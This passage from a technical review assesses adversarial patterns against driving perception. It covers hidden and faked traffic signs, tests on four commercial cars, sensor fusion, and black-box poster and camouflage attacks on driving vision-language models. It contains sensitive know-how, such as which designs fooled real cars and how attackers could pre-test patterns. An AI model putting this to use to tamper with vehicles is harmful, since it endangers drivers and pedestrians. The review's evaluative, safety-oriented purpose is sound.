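End-to-end driving networks, which turn camera images directly into steering and speed, are also sensitive to faint patterns, but most of the evidence comes from digitally altered images. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) computed one faint pattern for each of 14 urban driving videos and added it to every frame. The pattern changed the predicted steering angle by an average of 29.2 and 25.6 degrees in two networks, but by only 3.5 degrees in a third. The networks processed recorded video and never controlled a car, so we can't tell whether a moving car would have recovered. Nobody could paint this pattern on real objects either, because it covers the sky and other traffic as well as the road. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attacked driving networks with transformer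 components while they controlled a simulated car, but also altered the camera images digitally.

The nearest physical counterpart to these subtle perturbations is conspicuous. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Abdo and colleagues (2026) mounted a large screen on the back of a lead car in the CARLA simulator. A rear-facing camera watched the victim's car, and the system switched between prepared images to draw that car onto another route. The attack diverted the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes, and the researchers also demonstrated it on a small robot car. Much of this success probably comes from constantly correcting the victim's course, so the result doesn't carry over to a pattern painted on a truck.

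### How noticeable are the patterns?

Most of the patterns in physical tests are plainly visible, and researchers often call them stealthy without checking. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. Twenty stressed that their patterns were natural or stealthy, but 11 of those included no experiment to test the claim, and only five used human participants.

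They then had 126 people rate the naturalness of 2,688 simulator images of cars on a five-point scale. Clean cars scored 3.93 on average, and the most natural of five well-known attacks scored 2.77. People rated a pattern as less natural when they looked more at the vehicle, which suggests that the patterns also attract attention. Patterns looked more natural from further away, and one attack that looked less natural than another overall looked more natural from certain angles. An image from a single angle is therefore weak evidence that a pattern looks natural.

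Other studies measure something close to noticeability. Fang and colleagues asked people which of three methods produced the pattern that best matched the surroundings. People chose the team's own method in 53% of cases when its pattern imitated the area around the vehicle, and in 85% when it imitated something typical of the scene. A pattern can match better than the other two and still look odd on a car. In a study that used an image generator to design sign-like pictures, 68% of participants mistook pictures from an earlier method for real traffic signs. Those pictures hardly count as subtle attacks, because they fooled people as well.

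Changes to digital images can be very hard to notice. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean images with images containing an altered patch. They picked out the altered one 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for an older method. The study did not involve driving, and participants judged digital images, not printed copies. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, also keep their pattern faint by changing camera frames inside the car's software. They describe an earlier physical attack, which needed a large patch on the back of a truck, as easy for a driver to notice.

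Sato and colleagues showed 100 people still frames of a road from the driver's seat, told them that the car was steering itself, and asked whether they would take over. Even with the most visible version of the dirt, fewer than 25% said they would take over one second before the car would leave its lane. At 2.5 seconds before, when there was still time to react, fewer than 15% said they would take over with the two fainter versions, about the same as with a clean repair patch.

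The participants may well have seen the dirt, since the question was only whether it worried them. The researchers also excluded anyone who wanted to take over on the same road without a patch. Still, this is good evidence that a visible road pattern can be subtle enough not to make drivers take over, which is what matters to an attacker. The study used a local road, and Sato and colleagues expect even fewer drivers to react on a highway, where they would have to notice the patch from further away to respond in time.

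## Does fooling the network mean fooling the car?

Most of the success rates so far measure how often the network's output is wrong, often on single frames. A car's software decides when to brake or steer by combining many frames, sometimes with a map or data from another sensor, and in most cars a driver is still watching the road. Any of these can stop an error before it affects the car's motion, though later stages of the software can also make a small error larger.

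### Catching the sign in time to brake

Tracking is usually the first obstacle for an attacker. A tracker typically confirms an object only after several detections, then keeps it for typically up to three seconds if the detector loses it. A pattern meant to hide a stop sign therefore has to start working before the tracker confirms the sign and keep working until it is too late to brake.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether hiding a stop sign from a detector makes a car run it. They printed stop signs with published patterns designed to hide them from detectors, filmed them from a normal driving position between 45 and 4 metres away, and recorded how often four detectors found the sign in each distance range. They then simulated a car approaching a stop sign and randomly dropped its detections to match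 the recorded rates. With the most successful combination of pattern and detector, the detector missed the sign in 71% of frames. Yet the car never crossed the stop line with any of the patterns, in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

The patterns failed at the distances where the car must detect the sign in time to stop. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake. One pattern hid the sign from its detector 53% of the time overall, but the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away. The 71% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because it includes misses in frames where the sign was too far away to detect. Averaged over the same distance ranges, that detector missed a clean sign 66% of the time.

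Wang and colleagues then designed patterns for the distances at which a car has to decide whether to stop, and the share of runs in which the car failed to stop rose by about 70 percentage points. *AdROD* (2026) reports a later simulation with a pattern of this kind. The car had to detect the sign in three frames within a short window, two of them consecutive, before it began to brake. It stopped safely in front of a clean sign at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With the pattern on the sign, missed stops rose quickly with speed, probably because a faster car has fewer frames in which to detect the sign and has to detect it from further away. Fully matching the pattern's brightness to the surroundings weakened it, but the car still missed more than 10% of stops at 40 km/h.

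Tracking is therefore a real obstacle, but an attacker who knows about it can design for it.

### Four cars on a parking structure

Carmakers don't publish their sign-recognition software, so the only way to find out whether these patterns fool it is to drive past them. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) did this with four popular car models sold in the United States, all from 2023 or 2024. They chose the three sign-hiding methods that had already worked in physical tests on networks the patterns weren't built on: a version of the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, and two later methods known as SIB and FTE. They used each method to build patterns on two publicly available detectors, which gave six designs for each type of sign.

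Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, so there were five functions to test and 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of an empty parking structure in afternoon sun, and watched the dashboard. All the cars recognised the clean signs every time.

| Car | Sign | Designs that hid the sign | Remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|
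| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The pattern had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar networks. But the two designs that worked hid the stop sign from the second car on all three drives.

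The original success rates didn't predict which designs would work. FTE had the highest rate, at 89.8%, but hid no signs from any car, while the version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers had the lowest, at 18.9%, and was one of the two designs that succeeded. Wang and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer might make its detector less likely to report a sign in order to avoid false alarms, which would make signs easier to hide, but they couldn't inspect the software to check.

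They estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That is generous, because it counts every model from five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four. The test also shows only what the dashboard displayed, not whether a car would have driven through a junction. That depends on whether the car acts on the signs it recognises, and on the driver, who can still see a stop sign with stickers on it.

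### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

To find out why so many designs failed, the researchers showed each stationary car a clean sign for one to three seconds. They then hid the sign, waited for up to a minute, and drove past the place where it had been. In every trial, three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars store a sign with its position and discard it only after passing that position, however long that takes. Ordinary tracking keeps a sign for a much shorter time.

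With such a memory, a hiding pattern has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, while a pattern that imitates a sign has to succeed only once. If $p_i$ is the chance of success at moment $i$, and the $m$ moments are independent, then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1-p_i)$$

Suppose an attack is tested at 20 independent moments. A hiding pattern has to work at all of them, so if it has a 90% chance at each moment, its overall chance of success is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. A fake sign has to work only once, so with just a 10% chance at each moment, its overall chance is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

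Successive frames are not really independent, because they show the same pattern in the same light from nearly the same angle. If a pattern fools the network in one frame, it will probably fool it in the next. This helps someone who wants to hide a sign and hinders someone who wants to fake one:

| How the 20 moments are related | Hiding, 90% each | Faking, 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 12% | 88% |
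| Five groups of four that always agree | 59% | 41% |
| All 20 always agree | 90% | 10% |

In the car tests, every combination either succeeded on all three drives or failed on all three, so the results look more like the bottom of this table than the top. But three drives per combination are too few to be sure.

A faster car gives the software fewer chances to memorise a sign. If the sign comes into range at distance $d$, the car travels at speed $v$ and memorising takes time $t$, the software has about $m = d/(vt)$ chances. From 50 metres away, a car takes 22 seconds to reach the sign at 5 mph and less than four at 30 mph. If memorising takes one second, the slow car has about 22 chances and the fast one about four. If those four chances are independent, a pattern that hides the sign 90% of the time on each one would defeat all four 66% of the time. The low speed in the parking structure,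 chosen for safety, may therefore have made the cars look harder to fool than they would be on a street.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to measurements of printed patterns at different distances. They averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of up to one second. In this study, the attacker had full access to the detector.

| Hiding method | Average success per frame | Estimated success with memory |
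|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' stickers | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The stickers hid the sign in every frame between 25 and 30 metres away but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and a product of success rates across the approach is low if the rate for any one stretch is low. SIB's other version, which fakes signs, fooled the detector in only about a third as many frames as the hiding version, yet its estimated success with memory was 87.6%.

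Tests on real cars agree with the prediction for fake signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, researchers drove two commercial cars past their sign-like posters ten times per scenario, clearing the cars' memory between drives. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning in 97% of all drives. These posters differed from the hiding patterns and were newer, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

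Memory can't fully explain why most of the attacks failed in the hiding test either. The first car had no such memory and still resisted all six designs, while the one car that was fooled did have it. A large part of the reason is probably that the designs transferred poorly from public detectors to the carmakers' own networks.

### Small errors that grow

The later stages of the software can amplify an error instead of dampening it. The vehicle pattern of Ju and colleagues shifted a neighbouring car's apparent position by only about half a metre, but the prediction software projected that drift forward, and the predicted path was wrong by about three metres on average. The planner often reacted by braking hard, which the researchers defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second squared. A sudden large error might well have had less effect, because a tracker can reject a jump more easily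 than a steady, plausible drift.

Those results come from recorded driving. The car's braking never changed what its camera recorded next, so the experiment couldn't show whether the car would have recovered or caused a collision. In a closed-loop test, the car's movement changes what the camera records next. The car can then correct itself, or it can move into unfamiliar positions where its network performs worse.

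Zeng and colleagues ran such a test on ten simulated routes with a driving network that controls the whole car. They altered one camera frame in every ten. The table shows the average results across the routes for their method and three others.

| Attack | Route completed | Collisions per route | Share of driving off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 42% | 2.7 | 15% |
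| PGD | 23% | 2.4 | 16% |
| Natural-looking colour changes | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Zeng and colleagues' method | 17% | 1.5 | 40% |

The colour changes reduced route completion the most, but they only stopped the car from moving. Stopping can be dangerous on a motorway, but it is a different failure from driving off the road, so route completion is hard to interpret without the other columns. The car travelled furthest under the fast gradient sign method, which also caused the most collisions, perhaps partly because a car that keeps moving has more opportunities to hit something.

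These figures show how badly a network can drive when someone alters its input, but we can infer little from them about roadside attacks. The attacker needs gradients from part of the target network and access to its camera stream. Computing one altered frame took almost seven seconds, which is workable in a simulator that can pause but too slow for a moving car. The attack also succeeded less often in single-frame tests when the researchers made the altered images for a different driving network, with success rates of 13% in one direction and 47% in the other.

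*Off the Rails* (2026) comes closer to a physical attack because it uses one fixed patch that works across many frames. On one recorded drive, the patch raised the collision rate of two driving networks from 16.7% to 33.3% and of a third from 8.3% to 25.0%. A patch of random texture left collision rates unchanged, so adding a busy surface was not enough to raise them. These percentages are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that they come from about a dozen scenes. Across all the recorded drives, one of the two networks that had reached 33.3% was much less affected, with a collision rate of at most 3.7%.

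The paper counted the optimised patch as 100% successful against all four networks it tested. By the same measure, the random texture was also 100% successful against one network, but it caused no additional collisions, so this kind of success rate evidently doesn't measure danger.

### Can lidar or radar overrule the camera?

Paint that makes a truck look like open road to a camera should leave the distances measured by lidar and radar mostly unchanged, so a second sensor will probably help with solid objects. It helps much less with information conveyed only by paint or colour. Lidar can detect a sign's flat plate but usually can't read the sign, and it can't tell a red light from a green one.

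How much a second sensor helps also depends on how the software combines data from the two. In one design, the software produces a separate list of objects from each sensor's data, and a rule determines what happens when the lists disagree. Many recent networks instead merge the camera and lidar data in their middle layers and learn during training how much weight to give each. Such a network has no separate lidar result to check against the camera's, and if it gives the camera data a lot of weight, a disturbance in the image can affect the final decision.

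*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tests two networks of this kind, TransFuser and InterFuser, in closed-loop simulation. It disturbs only the cameras, not lidar or the other sensors. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle (0.6) and runs a red light (0.7) scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 42.

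One attack by Sahu and colleagues adds a faint pattern, made without access to the driving network, that fills the image with objects that aren't there. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 in every frame, TransFuser's score fell from 100 to 5 and InterFuser's from 74 to 50. They attribute InterFuser's smaller losses to its separate safety controller, which restricts what the car may do. The controller also made the car so slow that it ran out of time on the route even without an attack.

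The exact scores deserve little weight because they come from one route 1,130 metres long. With half the budget, TransFuser scored 23 when the pattern was in every frame but only 1 when it was in every fourth frame, which is hard to explain except by chance. Under some other disturbances, InterFuser even scored higher than it did with clean images. It seems clear, though, that working lidar didn't prevent serious failures.

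Zeng and colleagues found the same with TransFuser on single frames. They changed only the camera images and caused what they counted as a safety violation in 88% of ordinary scenes and 69% of complex ones. The striped patterns that Bhupathiraju and colleagues used against stereo cameras also affected a system that combined stereo with lidar.

Neither simulation study compared a network with lidar to the same network without it, so we can't tell how much worse the failures would have been with cameras alone. Neither included radar or tested the design that should resist best, in which an independent lidar detection overrides a camera result that the road is clear. Even that design is vulnerable, because an attacker can target both sensors. Ju and colleagues cite earlier work that hid an object from camera and lidar at the same time, though it used the object's shape rather than a surface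 pattern.

Maps are another possible check. A car whose map records a stop sign at a junction doesn't need to detect the sign, and it could treat a 5 km/h limit on a main road as a possible error. But maps go out of date and can't list temporary signs. They played no part in the parking-structure test, where every sign was temporary. Of 13 car brands with sign recognition that Wang and colleagues looked up, 12 mentioned only the camera in their manuals and websites.

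### Who could do this, and how?

The attacks in these studies require different kinds of access. To alter camera frames inside the car, an attacker must first break into its software, and Nguyen and colleagues showed on their small cars that overwriting the steering commands is then easier. Putting a patch on a sign requires no access to the car, but the attacker has to design the patch without knowing the target network. The rear-mounted screen of Sun and colleagues falls between these two. It requires a second vehicle with its own cameras and a driving network similar to the victim's, which they assume an attacker could identify from the make and model. They suggest that an attacker might make this effort to divert, for example, a passenger in an unfamiliar city or a vehicle carrying cash.

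The low success rate against commercial cars is less reassuring if the attacker can test designs beforehand. Someone who rents the same model of car can print several designs, drive past each one and keep whichever works. Wang and colleagues took a little over two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each. Two of the six designs worked against the one vulnerable function.

It is also easier to cause harm at a junction by stealing the stop sign or covering it with paint, which works on every car and driver. But people don't notice anything wrong with a subtly altered sign, so it may stay in place for months while most traffic stops as usual.

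There seems to be no documented case of anyone using an optimised pattern against other people's cars on a public road. Attackers may have little interest in doing so because easier alternatives exist. Such a case would also be hard to recognise, because investigators would have to suspect the sign, preserve it and test it on the software version the car was running.

### The same mistake in every car

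Human drivers miss signs too, but different drivers mostly do so for different reasons and at different times. Cars with the same software and cameras tend to fail on the same input. Suppose a fleet misses one stop sign in every 10,000 it passes, and 500 of its cars reach a particular junction each day. If the misses are random, one car runs the stop sign there about every 20 days. The average failure rate would be the same if every miss happened at the one sign in 10,000 whose stickers or dirt fool the network. If that sign is at this junction, up to 500 cars run it every day, while the fleet stops at all the others.

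A test that measures only the average can't distinguish these two fleets. The stop-sign function that failed on all three drives under two designs looks like the second kind. In a car that only assists its driver, the driver often corrects such a mistake, but a driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to do so.

Shared software also lets the carmaker correct the fault in every car with one update after the first report, which is impossible with human drivers. Because patterns often transfer poorly between networks, an altered sign is more likely to affect a single brand than all the traffic at a junction.

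### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155, which applies to new cars in the European Union and many other countries, requires a carmaker to run an audited system for managing cyber security. The carmaker must assess the risks to each vehicle type, protect against them, test the protections and monitor for attacks after the cars are sold. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires that cyber-attacks do not impair the system, and compliance with Regulation 155 counts as proof. Neither regulation sets a minimum score for resisting printed or painted patterns, so whether a car is tested against them depends largely on whether the carmaker's own risk assessment includes them.

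ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It includes errors caused by a trained model's inadequate performance, even when nothing is broken and nobody is attacking, so it is relevant to dirt and wear as well as stickers. It is a voluntary specification. The United States, where Wang and colleagues tested their four cars, does not use the UN approval system. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards.

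## Are transformers and vision-language models less sensitive to texture?

Most of the evidence so far comes from CNNs, whose early layers can respond only to small fragments of the image. A vision transformer has no such restriction. It cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, so a 224-pixel image gives 196 patches, and it converts each patch into a list of numbers. Every layer then updates each list with a weighted mix of information from all the patches, a step known as attention:

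$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j \qquad\text{with}\qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $v_j$ is the information from patch $j$. The weight $a_{ij}$ is large if $q_i$, computed from patch $i$, is similar to $k_j$, computed from patch $j$. Both $q_i$ and $k_j$ contain $d$ numbers. The first layer can therefore combine information from patches at opposite corners of a stop sign, which a CNN can do only in its deeper layers.

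Vision transformers still use some convolution. Caro and colleagues point out that these models convert every image patch with the same learned weights, which amounts to sliding one set of filters across the image in patch-wide steps.

A vision-language model (VLM) connects an image network, usually a vision transformer, to a language model. It can answer questions about a street scene or recommend an action in words.

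### What driving systems use in 2026

Carmakers publish little about their networks, but the available descriptions suggest that transformers have joined convolution more than they have replaced it.

Openpilot is the clearest case because its software is open. Its driving model previously used EfficientNet, a CNN. The release notes for *openpilot 0.11* describe a vision network, FastViT, which is a hybrid with convolutional early stages, and a small transformer that chooses driving actions based on the last two seconds. The system still detects lane lines, but only to display them. Sato and colleagues designed their dirt patterns for a version from around 2020, so the reported success rates may not hold for 0.11.

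Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses two image networks side by side. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a "sensor fusion encoder", which combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and a VLM trained with Google's Gemini for rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle next to a clear lane. Both are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller networks to imitate them. Waymo does not say whether the encoder is convolutional. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) adds that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness, so the VLM only supplies hints.

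Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* confirms that Waymo's cars run this hybrid and finds the approach similar to what Tesla and Wayve describe. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Kurek outlines large models that turn camera pixels directly into control commands, which could be convolutional, transformer or hybrid networks. NVIDIA's *What are the best open-source AI models* (2026) recommends Alpamayo 1.5, which combines vision, language and driving actions, as a starting point for developers, but that doesn't show what runs in cars on the road.

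There is hardly any public information about the cheaper cars that only read signs or keep to a lane. Results on CNNs therefore still matter, and results on transformers matter more than they did a few years ago.

### Which cues transformers learn from

*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that earlier studies found transformers less biased towards texture than CNNs but more biased than people. Much of that work used the disputed cue-conflict images. On Kim and colleagues' newer images, which present each cue separately, five transformer variants scored 0.72–0.83 for shape and 0.61–0.75 for texture, and each scored higher for shape. The variant with the largest gap, CMT, also contains convolutional layers, so convolution evidently doesn't make a network biased towards texture in every case. Kim and colleagues warn against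 comparing these scores with those of CNNs, because they trained the transformers with more varied image alterations.

Mütze and colleagues made a closer comparison on street scenes by repeating their cue experiment on Cityscapes with SegFormer, a transformer. SegFormer had 13.7 million parameters and the CNN had 15.9 million, and both were trained from random starting values. The table gives mean IoU in per cent on ordinary test images.

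| Cues available in training | CNN | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| All, but in grey | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| Shape and colour | 42.2 | 50.5 |
| Shape and brightness | 27.9 | 39.0 |
| Texture and colour | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Texture and brightness | 17.9 | 29.0 |
| Edges only | 13.4 | 11.3 |

The two networks performed almost equally with all cues available, but SegFormer did better with shape or texture alone, except when the only cue was edges. The order of the cues hardly changed between the networks.

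SegFormer gained 12 points on texture with colour and 8 on shape with colour, whereas a network that mainly used shape should have gained mostly on shape. Some of these gains may come from the training settings, which differed between the two designs. A network that can learn from one cue also may not rely on it when all are available. Still, a transformer trained on street scenes can use texture, and nothing here suggests that it would ignore misleading texture.

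### Coarser patterns, same weakness

A CNN's small shared filters bias it towards fine detail, so a network without them should be vulnerable to different perturbations. Caro and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by using PGD to attack a ResNet-18 and transformers with patches two, four or eight pixels wide. They stopped training the ResNet-18 at about 80% accuracy, roughly the transformers' level.

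The perturbations for every transformer had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for the ResNet-18. Smaller patches led to finer perturbations, much as smaller filters do in a CNN. Giving each patch position its own learned weights, which removes the hidden convolution in the first step, made the perturbations coarser still. Nearly every attack still succeeded, so these differences did not make the networks safer.

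Chen and colleagues also ran their filtering test on three larger transformers and found a similar shift. When only the lowest frequencies were left, the transformers were 10–20 points less accurate on attacked images than on ordinary ones, while the CNNs had shown almost no gap. Low and middle frequencies caused most of the transformers' drop in accuracy.

This comparison is less well controlled than the one by Caro and colleagues. One of the transformers, ViT-B/16, uses patches 16 pixels wide, which would divide a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 photograph into only four patches. Researchers usually enlarge the photographs for such networks, and enlarging a 32-pixel image to 224 pixels moves all its original content into the lowest seventh of the frequency range. If Chen and colleagues enlarged their photographs, part of the difference could come from image size.

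A weakness at lower frequencies could be worse for driving, because coarse patterns survive printing, distance and blur. With the focal length of 2,000 pixels used earlier, a pattern on a truck that repeats every 16 centimetres spans 16 pixels at 20 metres and about six at 50 metres. But both frequency studies used small photographs of everyday objects, so applying their results to road scenes is a guess.

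### Does a preference for shape protect a transformer?

*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, says that early claims of their robustness often rested on unfair comparisons between large transformers with extensive pre-training and smaller CNNs. The review still credits transformers' attention to shape for their better score on ImageNet-A, where they classified 28.1% of photographs correctly and comparable CNNs 6.5%. ImageNet-A is a doubtful way to compare the two, because its makers chose photographs that a ResNet-50, itself a CNN, had misclassified, and other CNNs will tend to misclassify them too. The photographs are also unaltered, so the score doesn't measure resistance to attack.

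*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested more directly whether transformers rely more on shape. It altered CIFAR-10 images so heavily that their texture no longer resembled the original, but their edges were better preserved and the CNN under study still labelled them correctly. If the transformer relied more on shape, it should have kept more of its normal accuracy on these images than a second CNN did. Instead, it kept 8–11 percentage points less.

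That result counts against a simple link between shape preference and human-like vision. But the researchers made the images with a CNN, which could also explain the result, because a second CNN probably shares many of the first one's features. *In Transformer We Trust?* notes that adversarial examples do not transfer easily between CNNs and transformers in either direction. Features that a CNN can still detect may not transfer easily to transformers either.

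### A study that found vision-language models robust

Poor transfer also matters for the most encouraging result on driving. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six VLMs to name traffic signs, choose a steering direction and find vehicles. Before fine-tuning, the models named at most 31% of the signs correctly. The researchers then tested the fine-tuned models on three attacks not used in training: shadows cast on signs, the dirt patterns of Sato and colleagues, and a vehicle camouflage called RAUCA.

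The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The averages for the VLMs cover the versions trained separately for each task.

| Task and attack | Ordinary networks | Six VLMs, average |
|---|---|---|
| Signs, shadows | 39 (CNN), 73 (transformer) | 13 |
| Steering, dirt on the road | 40 | 8 |
| Finding vehicles, camouflage | 33–35 | 5 |

The VLMs' average loss is below 8% according to the paper's abstract, but 8.7 points when calculated from its detailed results. That is still far less than the ordinary networks lost.

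The small transformer did much worse under shadows than the CNN, so attention alone did not protect it. Shadows are coarse changes, so this would fit the finding that coarse patterns do the most damage to transformers, although one transformer and one CNN are too few to settle it. Most of the VLMs also contain a vision transformer, but a much larger one with far more pre-training. Their advantage could come from scale and training data, which would make this another unfair comparison, and the language component may add nothing.

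More importantly, the researchers tested VLMs only with attack patterns made for other networks. Their results therefore measure how well those patterns transfer and can't establish that VLMs are "inherently robust".

### A study that misled one

Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, attacked Dolphins, a VLM designed for driving. With full access to the model, they optimised paint for a whole car in the CARLA simulator. They pushed the output of the image network, and of the layer that passes it to the language model, as far as possible from the output for a normally painted car. Because they did not aim for a particular wrong answer, the same paint could disturb the answers to many different questions.

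They counted how often Dolphins gave a wrong answer about what to do (planning), what would happen next (prediction) and what was there (perception).

| Paint on the car | Planning | Prediction | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random texture | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RAUCA | 14% | 40% | 18% |
| Kong and colleagues' texture | 78% | 56% | 28% |

Random paint clearly changed the model's internal values and the wording of its answers but caused no errors by this count, so an unusual surface alone was not enough to mislead it. Surfaces optimised for the model misled it in 54% of cases on average.

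The test conditions differed considerably from real driving. The simulated camera was only 5 or 10 metres from the car and looked down at it at angles of 22.5 to 67.5 degrees, much steeper than the view from behind a windscreen. The attack weakened as the angle became shallower. Kong and colleagues also acknowledge that the attack works mainly against models to which the attacker has full access.

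The two studies are consistent. VLMs seem to resist patterns made for other kinds of network, but they are vulnerable to patterns made for them. Both studies tested RAUCA, which was designed for ordinary vehicle detectors, and in both it affected VLMs less than an attack affects the network it was made for. It lowered the six fine-tuned models' accuracy by 5 points on average and misled Dolphins in 24% of cases, though these figures measure different things. Paint optimised for Dolphins misled it more than twice as often.

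### Attacks without access to the model

An attacker may not need access to the model's internals. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested posters on a simulated bus shelter and a motorway billboard. The posters were optimised using only a VLM's answers, with about 6,000 queries each. Some of the same researchers worked on the robustness study. Three driving VLMs, including Dolphins, recommended the intended unsafe action in 73.5–76% of frames, compared with 4–6% normally. The errors lasted for six to eight sampled frames in a row, or three to four seconds, which is too long for most tracking software to filter out as a glitch.

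These posters are conspicuous, so they are better evidence of VLMs' general vulnerability than of their sensitivity to subtle texture. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) found that posters made for one of the three models kept 73–91% of their success against another. The paper attributes this largely to image networks derived from CLIP, a widely used model trained on pictures with captions. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the model with a somewhat different image network was almost as vulnerable to other models' posters (0.81) as the most vulnerable one (0.82). But if carmakers do build on the same few public image networks, one poster could affect several brands. Patterns made for ordinary sign detectors, by contrast, have mostly failed to transfer to commercial cars.

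Models that can read are also vulnerable to misleading written signs. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) cites a typography attack of this kind on driving models. This weakness differs from texture sensitivity because the words affect the model through their meaning.

Even a VLM that resisted every texture perturbation would protect a car only if it responded in time. MohajerAnsari and colleagues found that one of their models took 851 milliseconds per image on a data-centre chip. A car at 30 mph travels about 11 metres in that time. A newer model took 80 milliseconds on the same kind of chip, which is within the usual 100-millisecond limit, but the computers in cars are less powerful. In a design like Waymo's, a faster network handles sudden hazards, so its sensitivity to texture matters more for emergency braking than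 the VLM's.

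## What makes a driving network less sensitive to texture, and at what cost?

If CNNs fail on altered surfaces because they rely on texture, training them to use shape should help. Researchers have tried this in several ways, but a network that copes better with camera noise may do no better in bad weather, or against someone who designs a pattern to fool it. Other remedies target small pixel changes, fine frequencies or patches and leave shape aside. (Wider receptive fields in flow networks, a second sensor and a car's memory for signs, all described earlier, can help too.)

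### Training towards shape

Training on stylised images, which give each photograph the texture of a random painting, made a ResNet-50 choose shape far more often in the cue-conflict test. In *Increasing the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models with Painting-by-Numbers*, Kamann, Güssefeld and colleagues (2020) wanted the same effect for street scenes. Style transfer on Cityscapes gave them noisy images, and training on those could make a network tolerate noise whether or not it used shape more.

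They used the dataset's label maps instead. They filled each class with one random colour, so that all the road in an image might be pink and all the cars green, and blended the result with the photograph:

$$I_{\text{blend}} = \alpha P + (1-\alpha) I$$

Here $P$ is the coloured map and $I$ is the photograph. For a network with a ResNet-50 backbone, α ranged from 0.70 to 0.99, so little of the real texture remained. Half the images in each training step were blends and half were ordinary photographs. The table gives mean IoU in per cent on Cityscapes images with simulated corruptions that neither network had trained on.

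| Test images | Ordinary training | With coloured images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.6 | 76.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 10.7 | 35.7 |
| Speckle noise | 37.7 | 56.7 |
| Defocus blur | 55.2 | 53.5 |
| JPEG compression | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Fog | 56.2 | 61.0 |
| Frost | 19.0 | 22.9 |
| Snow | 12.9 | 10.6 |

The gain on noise is large, and training took only 2.5% longer. Fog scores improved with all five backbones tested, while snow scores barely changed. Scores on compressed images fell with all five, and with Xception-41 they fell from 38.5% to 15.7%. Kamann and colleagues describe most of their losses as marginal, but this one is not, and it would matter in a car that compresses its video. They suggest that compression damages real outlines and adds false ones, which would make a network that relies on outlines less accurate. Their main results do not cover deliberate attacks.

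They also replaced the texture of one class at a time with that class's average colour. The network trained with coloured images still found 78.6% of car pixels, compared with 24.5% for the ordinary network. For buildings, it found 51.2%, compared with the ordinary network's 88.9%. Cars have a distinctive outline, but buildings often fill the side of the frame without one, so a network that doesn't use texture has less information for identifying them.

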